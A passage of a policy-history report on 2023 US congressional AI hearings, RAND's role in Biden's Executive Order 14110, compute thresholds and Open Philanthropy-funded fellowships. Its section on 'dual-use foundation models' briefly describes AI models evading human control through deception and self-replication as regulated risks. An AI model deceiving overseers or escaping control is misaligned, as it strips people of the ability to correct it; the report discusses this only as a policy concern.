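Peters's own remarks shifted during the hearing. His opening statement covered biased decisions, deepfakes, jobs and Chinese competition, but not biological weapons or cyberattacks. In closing, he warned of "entirely new types of cyber and biological threats" alongside discrimination and loss of privacy. Matheny's testimony is the most likely source of the change, although Peters had prompted part of that testimony by asking about biotoxins, and his staff had interviewed Matheny beforehand.

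### The question of a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On April 19, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised the letter at a hearing of the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to the transcript, the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he first said that the greater risk was to pause "while our near-peer competitors leap ahead", and then asked whether other countries could be expected to stop too.

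Matheny testified with two executives whose companies work with the military: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a data software company, and Josh Lospinoso of Shift5, which protects weapons systems from cyberattack. All three opposed a six-month pause. Matheny thought a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible" and doubted that democracies would use the time well. He wanted democracies to stay ahead and write the safety rules, and said the October 2022 chip controls could at least delay China's access to compute. Sankar asked what would be different after five months and 29 days. Lospinoso said that adversaries would carry on and the United States would lose its say over ethical norms.

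The letter had also asked whether society should risk losing control to machines, but nobody on the panel took up that question. Peters came closest when he assured his colleagues that he was not a "robot apocalypse guy".

Later in the hearing, Eric Schmitt of Missouri asked what kept the witnesses awake at night. Matheny named new cyber and biological weapons, which he thought an adversary would most likely develop with AI models stolen from the United States or built with American chips. He said the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed to fix their cybersecurity. This concern about theft would apply even if developers had completely solved alignment.

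Matheny also gave the subcommittee a fairly detailed plan for regulation. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make companies report large computing clusters, large models and the training runs that produce them. Cloud companies with Pentagon contracts would have to check who their customers were before letting them train large models. He asked for research on controls inside AI chips that would stop anyone from developing large models without safeguards. He wanted the government to study how to break other countries' models, for example by corrupting their training data.

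Joe Manchin of West Virginia, the subcommittee's chairman, regretted how long Congress had taken to regulate the internet. He asked the witnesses to form a small team and send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days. His request gave a think tank and two companies with military business a chance to shape a bill before anyone had written one. The transcript does not include what they sent, so it does not show whether they influenced legislation.

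### Safety as a selling point

On June 22, Matheny gave the House science committee a threshold for his reporting plan, saying it could apply to work "involving over 10 to the 26th operations", or 100 trillion trillion calculations. A specific figure is much easier to trace through later documents than a general call for oversight.

Matheny also adapted his argument to the committee. Its chairman, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted to know how Congress could support innovation in the national interest, according to the published transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Matheny answered that safety would be good for business. He said a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He added that government safety standards had helped American aircraft and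 drug makers win customers' trust, and could do the same for AI companies.

One of his proposals was about alignment, although he did not use the word. He wanted the government to fund research into "designing agents that will persistently follow a set of values in all situations", which he listed as a possible "moonshot" together with chip controls and better safety tests. The reporting rules and customer checks he wanted companies to follow dealt mainly with misuse and theft.

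Rumman Chowdhury, a responsible AI fellow at Harvard, reached a similar view of regulation from a background in AI ethics. She said good governance helps innovation, just as brakes let people drive faster. She put more weight on outside scrutiny, arguing that independent researchers should have access to companies' models and legal protection for red teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find out what harm a system could enable. She was helping to organize a public red-teaming exercise for thousands of people, with White House support.

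Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, disagreed most sharply with Matheny. He argued that openness makes AI safer because universities, nonprofits and officials can inspect it. In April, Matheny had wanted to stop developers from openly releasing models that adversaries could misuse. The fourth witness, Shahin Farshchi of the venture capital firm Lux Capital, was more concerned that Google, Microsoft and Amazon would dominate AI because they owned the computing power. Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, so two of the five witnesses came from an investor and a company it had funded. The fifth witness was Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director.

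### Three think tanks on one panel

On September 19 Hassan chaired a hearing of the homeland security committee's panel on emerging threats, with Mitt Romney of Utah as the senior Republican. All three witnesses came from think tanks and had worked in government: Gregory Allen of CSIS at the Pentagon's AI center, Jeff Alstott of RAND on the National Security Council staff, and Murdick at the Department of Homeland Security. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that they disagreed about which threats to put first.

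Alstott was the most alarmed. He said that existing AI could already help terrorists cause pandemics with biological attacks, and that without safeguards a lone attacker could eventually kill millions. In his view, lack of information had been the last barrier to such attacks. Someone who knows how to design a nuclear bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, but a virus uses its victims' cells to copy itself. RAND was still comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, and he declined to discuss the intermediate results.

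Murdick thought the information barrier was already so low that chatbots might not matter much. He gave higher priority to screening the DNA that customers order from commercial suppliers and to managing genetic data better. Alstott also wanted DNA screening. They disagreed about whether controlling AI models would also prevent attacks, which depends on how much a terrorist could learn without AI.

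Allen described pathogens as part of a wider trend in which technology becomes so cheap that small groups can do what once took an army. In one month of the 2016 battle of Mosul, Islamic State fighters launched drones more than 300 times, and a typical drone cost $650. The American bioweapons program in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps with a handful of trained scientists, although its biological attacks failed. Allen also said that existing rules rely mainly on lists of known pathogens and could miss a new one designed with AI.

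They also gave different advice about who should act. Alstott wanted Congress to let one part of the government block a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. His six recommendations covered AI developers and DNA suppliers. Murdick would start by collecting reports of AI incidents, training more auditors and checking what powers existing agencies already had. He warned that a new agency given too much money too soon would make mistakes, and that regulators could become too close to the industry. Allen's view was closer to Alstott's. He thought existing agencies could handle AI built for a single purpose, but that general systems such as ChatGPT might need a new agency. He was speaking for himself, because CSIS takes no policy positions.

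Loss of control came up only briefly. Murdick said that nobody really knew how to build superintelligent systems, so the government should watch for signs of them while it dealt with harms that were already happening. Alstott recommended research on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model makes decisions by studying its internal computations. He told Hassan that people need this understanding before they can say with confidence what a model will and will not do, and that the research has to keep up as models grow more powerful.

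Hassan went further than the witnesses in hoping that Congress would eventually require all AI hardware to run only systems that were safe by design. In April, Matheny had suggested research into chip controls, but Murdick told Hassan that, as far as he knew, nobody had a clear idea of how to build them. She also told Alstott that a researcher at a Senate AI forum the week before had described getting Meta's model to explain how to develop a biological weapon, for $800 and a few hours of work.

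Before any witness spoke, Romney said he was more "terrified" than hopeful about AI. He listed solutions he had already heard about, including an international agreement, a new agency, tests before release and tracking of powerful chips. After the opening statements he said the hearing had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but that he had understood only about half of the recommendations. He said senators were not going to work out the technical details and draft a bill themselves. A chief executive would put somebody in charge and let that person hire experts, he said, and he asked the witnesses where in the government such a person should sit.

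Romney's reaction is the most vivid in any of these transcripts, but it is weak evidence that the witnesses influenced him, because he arrived with his fear of AI and the idea of an agency. The witnesses could help him decide what the agency should do, and Alstott named four places it could sit, including the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

Senators found weaknesses in some of the witnesses' proposals. Allen suggested requiring makers of deepfake software to leave out the faint flush that each heartbeat causes in a person's face. Computers can detect this flush, so analysts could identify forgeries by its absence. Romney objected that China, Russia and Iran would not comply. Allen agreed and said the rule would stop amateurs but not foreign intelligence services.

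James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted a definition of "responsible AI" that Congress could write into law. Alstott answered that the phrase meant little until lawmakers named the harms they wanted to prevent. Lankford also worried about where border-screening data would end up if the government gave it to AI companies. Allen said that officials needed flexibility to decide such questions case by case, but Lankford replied that "bureaucratic flexibility" alarmed him.

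### A calmer view on the same day

The Senate Intelligence Committee also held a hearing on AI and national security on September 19. The witnesses were Benjamin Jensen of CSIS; Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta; and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Tech Policy Press published a record of the hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

Ding challenged the competition framing. He distinguished a country's ability to invent a technology from its ability to spread it through the economy, and argued that Washington paid too much attention to invention. By his count, 29 Chinese universities met a basic standard in AI engineering, against 159 American ones. Chinese models still did worse than ChatGPT even on questions in Chinese. He advised the senators to keep calm and avoid "over-hyping" China. He reminded them that in 1969 the CIA had correctly judged that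 the Soviet Union was falling further behind in technology, although the prevailing view was that it was about to overtake the United States.

LeCun argued that open models gave the United States an advantage because American industry was unusually quick to pick up new ideas and would gain the most from sharing them. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat chairing the hearing, recalled social media companies promising to democratize access in the 1990s and did not think the guardrails had ever been put in place. Ding's view of the most powerful models was closer to Warner's. He pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered through an interface it controlled, so researchers could experiment while the company kept out Chinese developers.

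Jensen focused mostly on whether the government was ready to use AI. He said intelligence analysts had not been trained in basic data science and statistics, so they could not explain why they disagreed with a model. On the same day, his CSIS colleague Allen warned another set of senators about drones and pathogens. A witness's think tank is therefore a poor guide to which risks the witness will emphasize.

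Marco Rubio, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether the United States could risk limiting AI if an enemy had an "AI general". He also feared that an authoritarian government might start a war on the advice of a system trained on whatever officials thought their leaders wanted to hear. Ethics still came up in the security committees, but at this hearing a senator had to raise it. Ron Wyden of Oregon brought up bias in housing and health care, and asked LeCun to support his bill on testing algorithms. LeCun agreed with the principles but said he did not know the details.

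### Hearings with few think tanks

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held some of the best-known AI hearings of the period, including one in May 2023 at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach recorded each witness's employer and sector, then sorted passages of about three lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

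Leach found that industry witnesses often made three claims that senators then adopted. These were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman said OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change, but at the next hearing Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, spoke of both as productive uses of AI.

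Blumenthal also said that he did not expect a pause in AI development, and compared the industry to the Gold Rush. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for a pause. Rounds had dismissed the idea in April at a hearing where every witness opposed it. Senators of both parties thus rejected a pause whether or not its supporters were testifying, so it is hard to credit Matheny's testimony with the outcome.

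The study has weaknesses. Leach set out to find ideas that serve industry, gives examples without counting how often each idea came up, and does not describe any check by a second reader. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 people. The industry total appears to reach ten only if it includes Bengio and another professor, Gary Marcus, and Leach also classes both men as academics. The method also cannot show where senators got their ideas. They had heard about a race with China from NSCAI two years before Altman testified.

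Helen Toner of CSET, who testified at the last hearing, was the only one of the 21 witnesses from RAND, CSIS, CNAS or CSET. Leach classes her as an academic who formerly worked in the technology industry. Senators talked about competition with China from the first hearing on, so they did not need think tank witnesses to bring it up.

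## From RAND's recommendations to the October 2023 executive order

Jeff Alstott of RAND made six recommendations when he testified to Maggie Hassan's Senate panel on September 19, 2023. Forty-one days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter the following year that the order "captures all six" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). His only evidence is a footnote in which he invites readers to compare the hearing with the order, both of which are public.

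### Six requests and what became of them

In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott called for government oversight of powerful AI models at three stages. First, the developer gathers thousands of advanced chips in one place. It then trains the model on them, at a cost of millions of dollars and soon billions. Finally, it offers the model through a website it controls or publishes the model itself. Once the model is published, nobody can stop it from spreading. Alstott also wanted rules for companies that make DNA to order, because he feared that AI would help terrorists design a pathogen.

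The table compares his requests with the official text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| Alstott's request | What Biden ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them, and check who is running any very large computation | Owners report clusters that can do 10^20 operations per second. Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. No security standard for clusters | Weakened |
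| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold tell the government what protections they have | Threshold adopted, duty weakened |
| Independent assessors check these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests and what they did about them | Testing weakened, power to hold a release absent |
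| A safe harbor lets companies and agencies share safety and security problems | Nothing comparable for AI developers | Absent |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must check their customers | The White House science office writes a framework to encourage screening, and federal agencies make it a condition of research funding | Weakened |
| Sellers must screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers sequences, with criteria for dangerous ones but no set length | Weakened |

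Cruz overstated the match. Biden took up five of the six subjects and demanded less than Alstott on each of them.

RAND's recommendations and the executive order differed most over approval. Alstott wanted an independent assessor to look for risks before training, test the model at regular intervals and review it before release. Biden did not require companies to get permission at any stage. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring companies to report their current and planned training, their test results, and who held the model weights and how they protected them. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

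Even the order's testing rule only required companies to report results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, wrote guidance on red-team tests, a company had to report only the results of tests it had chosen to run. If those tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company had to disclose the finding and any safeguards it had added, but it could still release the model.

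Biden probably stopped short of licensing for legal reasons. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry but is hard to read as a power to license software. Alstott had proposed licensing to Congress, which could have created that power. But Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, so licensing remained under study.

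It is still not law. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump asked officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

The DNA rules came closer to what Alstott wanted. Federal agencies that fund life-science research were to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the screening framework, and the Department of Homeland Security was to test how well the screening worked. Since the government funds so much biology, most large suppliers would have had reason to follow the framework. But a buyer with private money could still use a company that did no screening.

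The safe harbor, which would have protected companies that disclosed problems with their own models, has no counterpart in Section 4, the part of the order on safety and security. Biden created an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure that could advise on responding to incidents. Elsewhere in the order, he asked the health department to set up a program to track clinical errors caused by AI. The White House may have thought that AI companies were already handling the matter, because in July they had promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about dangerous capabilities.

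### "Dual-use foundation models"

Biden's reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" is an export control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. To meet the order's definition, a model also needed at least tens of billions of parameters, which are mostly its weights, and usually had to be trained by self-supervision, for example by predicting the next word of a text without people labeling the answers.

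The last condition was danger. The model had to perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or a user had to be able to modify it easily until it did. The order gives three examples:

1. The model makes it much easier for people without expertise to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.
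3. It permits the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the order's definition even if its developer had built in safeguards to keep users from its dangerous abilities. That makes sense for models with public weights because, as the order states, people can remove the safeguards.

Weapons and cyberattacks involve misuse by people, while evading control is closer to what alignment researchers worry about. This example brought loss of control into a binding presidential document. Alstott did not ask for it. In his testimony, he included "progressively more general intelligence" in a list of threats and mentioned unexpected behavior in released models, but he did not mention deception.

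The phrase has a much closer match in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Without disinformation, this is the executive order's list, in the same sequence and partly in the same words.

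In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues explained that they meant AI systems that might learn to deceive their own users. They did not know whether models would develop that way, but thought it rash to dismiss the possibility. The order's wording is vaguer, because a model that "permits" evasion could be one that escapes its developers or one that helps a person hide from the authorities.

The paper had 24 authors, from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Centre for the Governance of AI and CNAS. None listed RAND as an employer. They thanked Helen Toner of CSET and Paul Scharre of CNAS for comments. One author, Tantum Collins, also worked on the National Security Council staff, according to an earlier Cruz letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, which cites a February 2024 document. The letter does not show that he was there while the White House was writing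 the order, so any explanation of how the phrase got into the order is a guess.

### How much is 10^26 operations?

A company has to know whether a rule applies before it trains a model, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues point to arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, tasks at which some models improved suddenly as developers trained them with more compute. But developers plan and pay for compute in advance, so governments use the amount as a stand-in for danger.

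Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. A chip at the limit in the October 2022 export controls could do 300 trillion operations per second, so ten thousand of them running at full speed would need about 386 days to reach the threshold. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, could do about 1,000 trillion per second, which would cut the time to about 116 days.

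Real training takes longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At a third of their top speed, the H100s need almost a year and the older chips more than three years. Alstott described 10^26 as several times larger than any AI system so far, so the threshold would not have covered any model already in use.

The order's limit for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, was much looser than Alstott's. Reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s, ten times the number of chips he suggested. Such a cluster could train a model past the 10^26-operation line in under 12 days. A company with 50,000 H100s did not have to report the cluster, although it did have to report any model it planned to train past that line.

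This gap mattered most for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Unless Commerce changed the criteria, a cloud company would have to report a foreign customer only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and the cluster exceeded the limit. A foreign company could therefore have rented 10,000 H100s for a year and trained a model with more than 10^26 operations without anyone reporting it. Alstott had wanted checks on every customer running a very large computation, American or foreign.

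Biden's order was stricter than Alstott had asked for in one respect. It set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. Ten thousand H100s could reach that in under three hours. The lower threshold fits Alstott's fear of engineered pathogens.

Compute is a crude measure of a model's capabilities, and it becomes less reliable over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and more efficient algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less compute. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's. It also imposed heavier duties, including model evaluations, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Even so, Biden's number caught on, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation,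 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as the standard trigger for extra scrutiny.

### RAND's part in the drafting

In mid-December 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote that RAND had played a key role in the order. According to Cruz's letter, Bordelon found that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on Section 4. Bordelon also reported, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, that Matheny and Alstott had worked together at the White House before joining RAND and were both well-known effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of helping others, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious dangers.

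RAND did not deny that it had helped with the order. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important White House action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that RAND exists to research important topics and share its expertise with policymakers, as DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports.

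RAND's later descriptions were narrower. Cruz writes that a spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true, because a chief executive can know that his staff's work is going into a document without writing any of it.

Sella Nevo, who directed a small RAND center on biological threats and emerging technologies, defended RAND more warmly. He told VentureBeat that Politico had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about something RAND had done for decades: "It is literally what we do." He said his center had not known about the order, though its work might have indirectly influenced parts of it that did not deal with security. His denial applied to his own center and did not address Alstott's role.

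At an all-hands meeting in October, a RAND employee also raised the concern that the organization's connection with its funder Open Philanthropy could damage its reputation for rigor and objectivity. This account comes from *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*, a second-hand summary on the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, and doesn't show how many colleagues agreed.

An AI researcher was more critical, telling Politico, in remarks repeated by the conservative site Liberty Nation, that RAND had turned from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions of the order. There would have been less to object to if RAND had only helped the administration write down its own priorities. But recommending policy is most of what think tanks do, and RAND was doing it in 1954 when it advised the Air Force on where to base its bombers. The fairer complaint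 is that the public learned of RAND's role from a reporter six weeks after the signing.

Cruz wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024, and gave him two weeks to answer. He asked for a detailed account of RAND's role and the names of everyone who had worked on the order or advised officials about it. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) notes that he also wanted a list of meetings.

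Cruz saw RAND's work as part of a wider effort by the administration to control what Americans could say online, but the documents give little support for that accusation. None of Alstott's six recommendations concerned speech, and the order's three dangers cover every item on the July paper's list except disinformation. Under Section 4, agencies were to study how to label AI-generated content and then label their own.

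Cruz's point about conflicts of interest was stronger. Matheny sat on the trust that helps choose the board of Anthropic, one of the companies the reporting rules would affect. But he weakened the point by calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. According to the Washington Examiner, most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, although Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

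### Where else the ideas could have come from

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records promises that several leading AI companies made in July 2023. They agreed to have internal and external testers examine new models more powerful than any then on the market, and to protect unreleased model weights. The testing topics are a strong clue to the origins of the October executive order.

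| Companies' testing topics, July | Test results that Biden required, October |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biological weapons |
| Cyber capabilities, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
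| Models copying themselves | Self-replication or propagation |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | (none) |

The same four topics in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence, and Alstott had specified none of them as test topics. Whoever wrote this part of Section 4 almost certainly worked from the July text or the same notes.

Bias and discrimination are the only topic that did not carry over into the order's reporting requirement. Biden addressed them at length elsewhere in the order, citing the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and telling agencies to enforce civil rights and consumer law. But the reporting requirement rested on a defense statute, and companies had to disclose tests for weapons and self-replication, not tests for bias. Self-replication is a loss-of-control concern, so the requirement gave that concern a legal basis while leaving out an ethics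 concern.

Nevo defended RAND by pointing out that the companies' July promises already covered model weights months before his center published its report on securing them. The dates support him about the report, but RAND may still have influenced the promises in another way, because Matheny had urged AI labs at a Senate hearing in April to fix their cybersecurity. Even so, the companies had good reason to guard their most valuable property without RAND's urging.

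The White House already believed that voluntary commitments were not enough. In July 2023 it called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations and announced more executive action. Scharre also wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments must lead to binding regulation. Customer checks had several advocates too. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023) proposed that cloud companies check customers who use at least as much compute as was used for models like GPT-4.

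Matheny's own recommendations that summer included some equally common ideas. In *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser 2023), an interview published after the order, he explained that researchers disagreed about when a catastrophe might come and whether it would involve cyberweapons, engineered diseases, disinformation or misaligned AI. He therefore preferred measures that would help in any of these cases: better testing, more safety research, stronger security at the labs, and caution about publishing models. Many people wanted the same things, so their presence in the order is weak evidence of RAND's influence.

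Two features of the order are more distinctive, and both first appear in this record in Matheny's testimony. In April he suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, large models and training runs, and Biden used that law to require reports on all three. In June he proposed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, about two weeks before Anderljung and colleagues mentioned the same figure in a footnote. That number was not an obvious choice, since the October paper on cloud companies suggested a lower starting point and the Europeans later chose a lower one.

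The strongest case for RAND's influence on the order therefore rests on what Matheny said in the spring, months before Alstott spoke to senators on September 19. By then the drafting was probably well advanced, and Alstott may have been telling them roughly what RAND had already told the White House.

White House officials also needed little persuading about compute. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired there in 2021, had argued for focusing on it in print since 2020. RAND could offer them a law to use, a compute threshold and people who knew how to draft the order. Alstott wanted an independent check that could block the release of a dangerous model, but the White House, which had RAND's drafts, settled for reporting requirements.

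## Fellows, staff moves and funders, 2022 to 2026

About two weeks before President Biden signed the executive order, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation also gave large grants to RAND and CNAS and supplied nearly all of CSET's money. The article treated the fellows and grants as one network, which critics thought was steering lawmakers' attention toward distant catastrophes and away from harm that AI was already doing.

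### How a nonprofit can pay government staff

Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the agency and the organization lending the employee agree on who pays. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan, but a nonprofit can also cover the whole cost of a full-time specialist. According to Politico, the act also lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill.

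Congressional offices were used to hosting scientists and technologists as fellows long before they took much interest in AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science sends them scientists, and the nonprofit TechCongress sends them technologists. In 2019, about 100 offices wanted one of the association's 30 fellows, and in 2020, TechCongress received seven offers for each of its fellows. Open Philanthropy cited these figures in 2021, when it invited applications for a similar program.

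Fellows take instructions from their host office. In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy expected congressional fellows to draft legislation, educate members, prepare for hearings and build coalitions. The funder has no formal say over these tasks, but it has power because it chooses the candidates from whom the offices pick.

### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Remco Zwetsloot got the idea for Horizon while hiring for CSET. He had a doctorate in political science, had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, and had joined the team that launched CSET in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, and he knew of few programs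 where he could send the technical people.

Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project until he could set up a nonprofit. In January 2022 it committed $2,869,940 to the first group of 15 fellows. It also published their names and hosts.

| Type of host | Fellows | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 10 | Brookings (2), Carnegie Endowment (2), Center for Health Security (2), CSET, CSIS, Nuclear Threat Initiative, Center for Democracy and Technology |
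| Executive branch | 3 | The Pentagon's policy office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the health department |
| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate Commerce subcommittee |

No one in this group went to RAND or CNAS. One fellow went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, the civil liberties group whose witness testified alongside Matheny in March 2023.

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risk. But Open Philanthropy designed the early program for people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. An August 2022 document found by Politico invited candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued "ideological diversity". Horizon's web page no longer had this language by October 2023. Applicants now answer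 written questions, sit for interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test.

The fellows then train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for officials. After that they approach possible hosts themselves, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. A fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in government, or the reverse.

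By October 2023 Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer write AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Young's fellow worked mainly on biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on the House science and Senate Commerce committees, and at RAND and CSET.

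The program has since grown several-fold. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, a job advertisement from early 2026, counted more than 80 fellows in full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 for 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a copy of Horizon's call for applicants, reported that over 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. When the total was still about 50 fellows, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. These figures include think tank jobs as well as government ones, so they do not show how many alumni stayed in government.

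The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time. Another fellow helped run the health department's program for free COVID tests and masks. Alumni have gone on to work at the State Department, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, on which Young sat.

Horizon is also recruiting more senior people. In 2023 most of its fellows earned $105,000 a year. For the group that starts in 2027, Horizon offers fellows $130,000 and has added senior fellowships that pay $190,000 or more. It expects senior fellows to lead teams and advise senior decision-makers.

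### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Most of the foundation's money came from Good Ventures, the private foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table lists the main grants from 2022 to 2025, with their purposes taken from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The information on the 2023 grant to Horizon comes from tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

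| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | First 15 fellows and some of their hosts | $2.9 million | Fellowships in AI and biosecurity policy |
| July 2022 | CNAS | $5.1 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
| After July 2022 | CNAS | $8.3 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
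| May 2023 | RAND | $16.5 million | Biosecurity research and recruitment |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | General support |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a center for China studies, research fund |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
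| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Same four purposes as October 2023 |

RAND's grants in the table total $43.5 million, which is a minimum because RAND received another grant in July 2024. The biosecurity award also seems to have grown after the foundation made it. Politico reported $10 million, Open Philanthropy later listed $14 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* gives $16.5 million.

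Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all six of these gifts to RAND. He spent part of five of them on training or recruiting people, and twice he also used the money for the new center for China studies. In 2019 the foundation's staff had worried that Washington's pursuit of a technological lead could make the dangers of AI worse. By 2023 the foundation was helping to fund RAND's research on China, the main rival.

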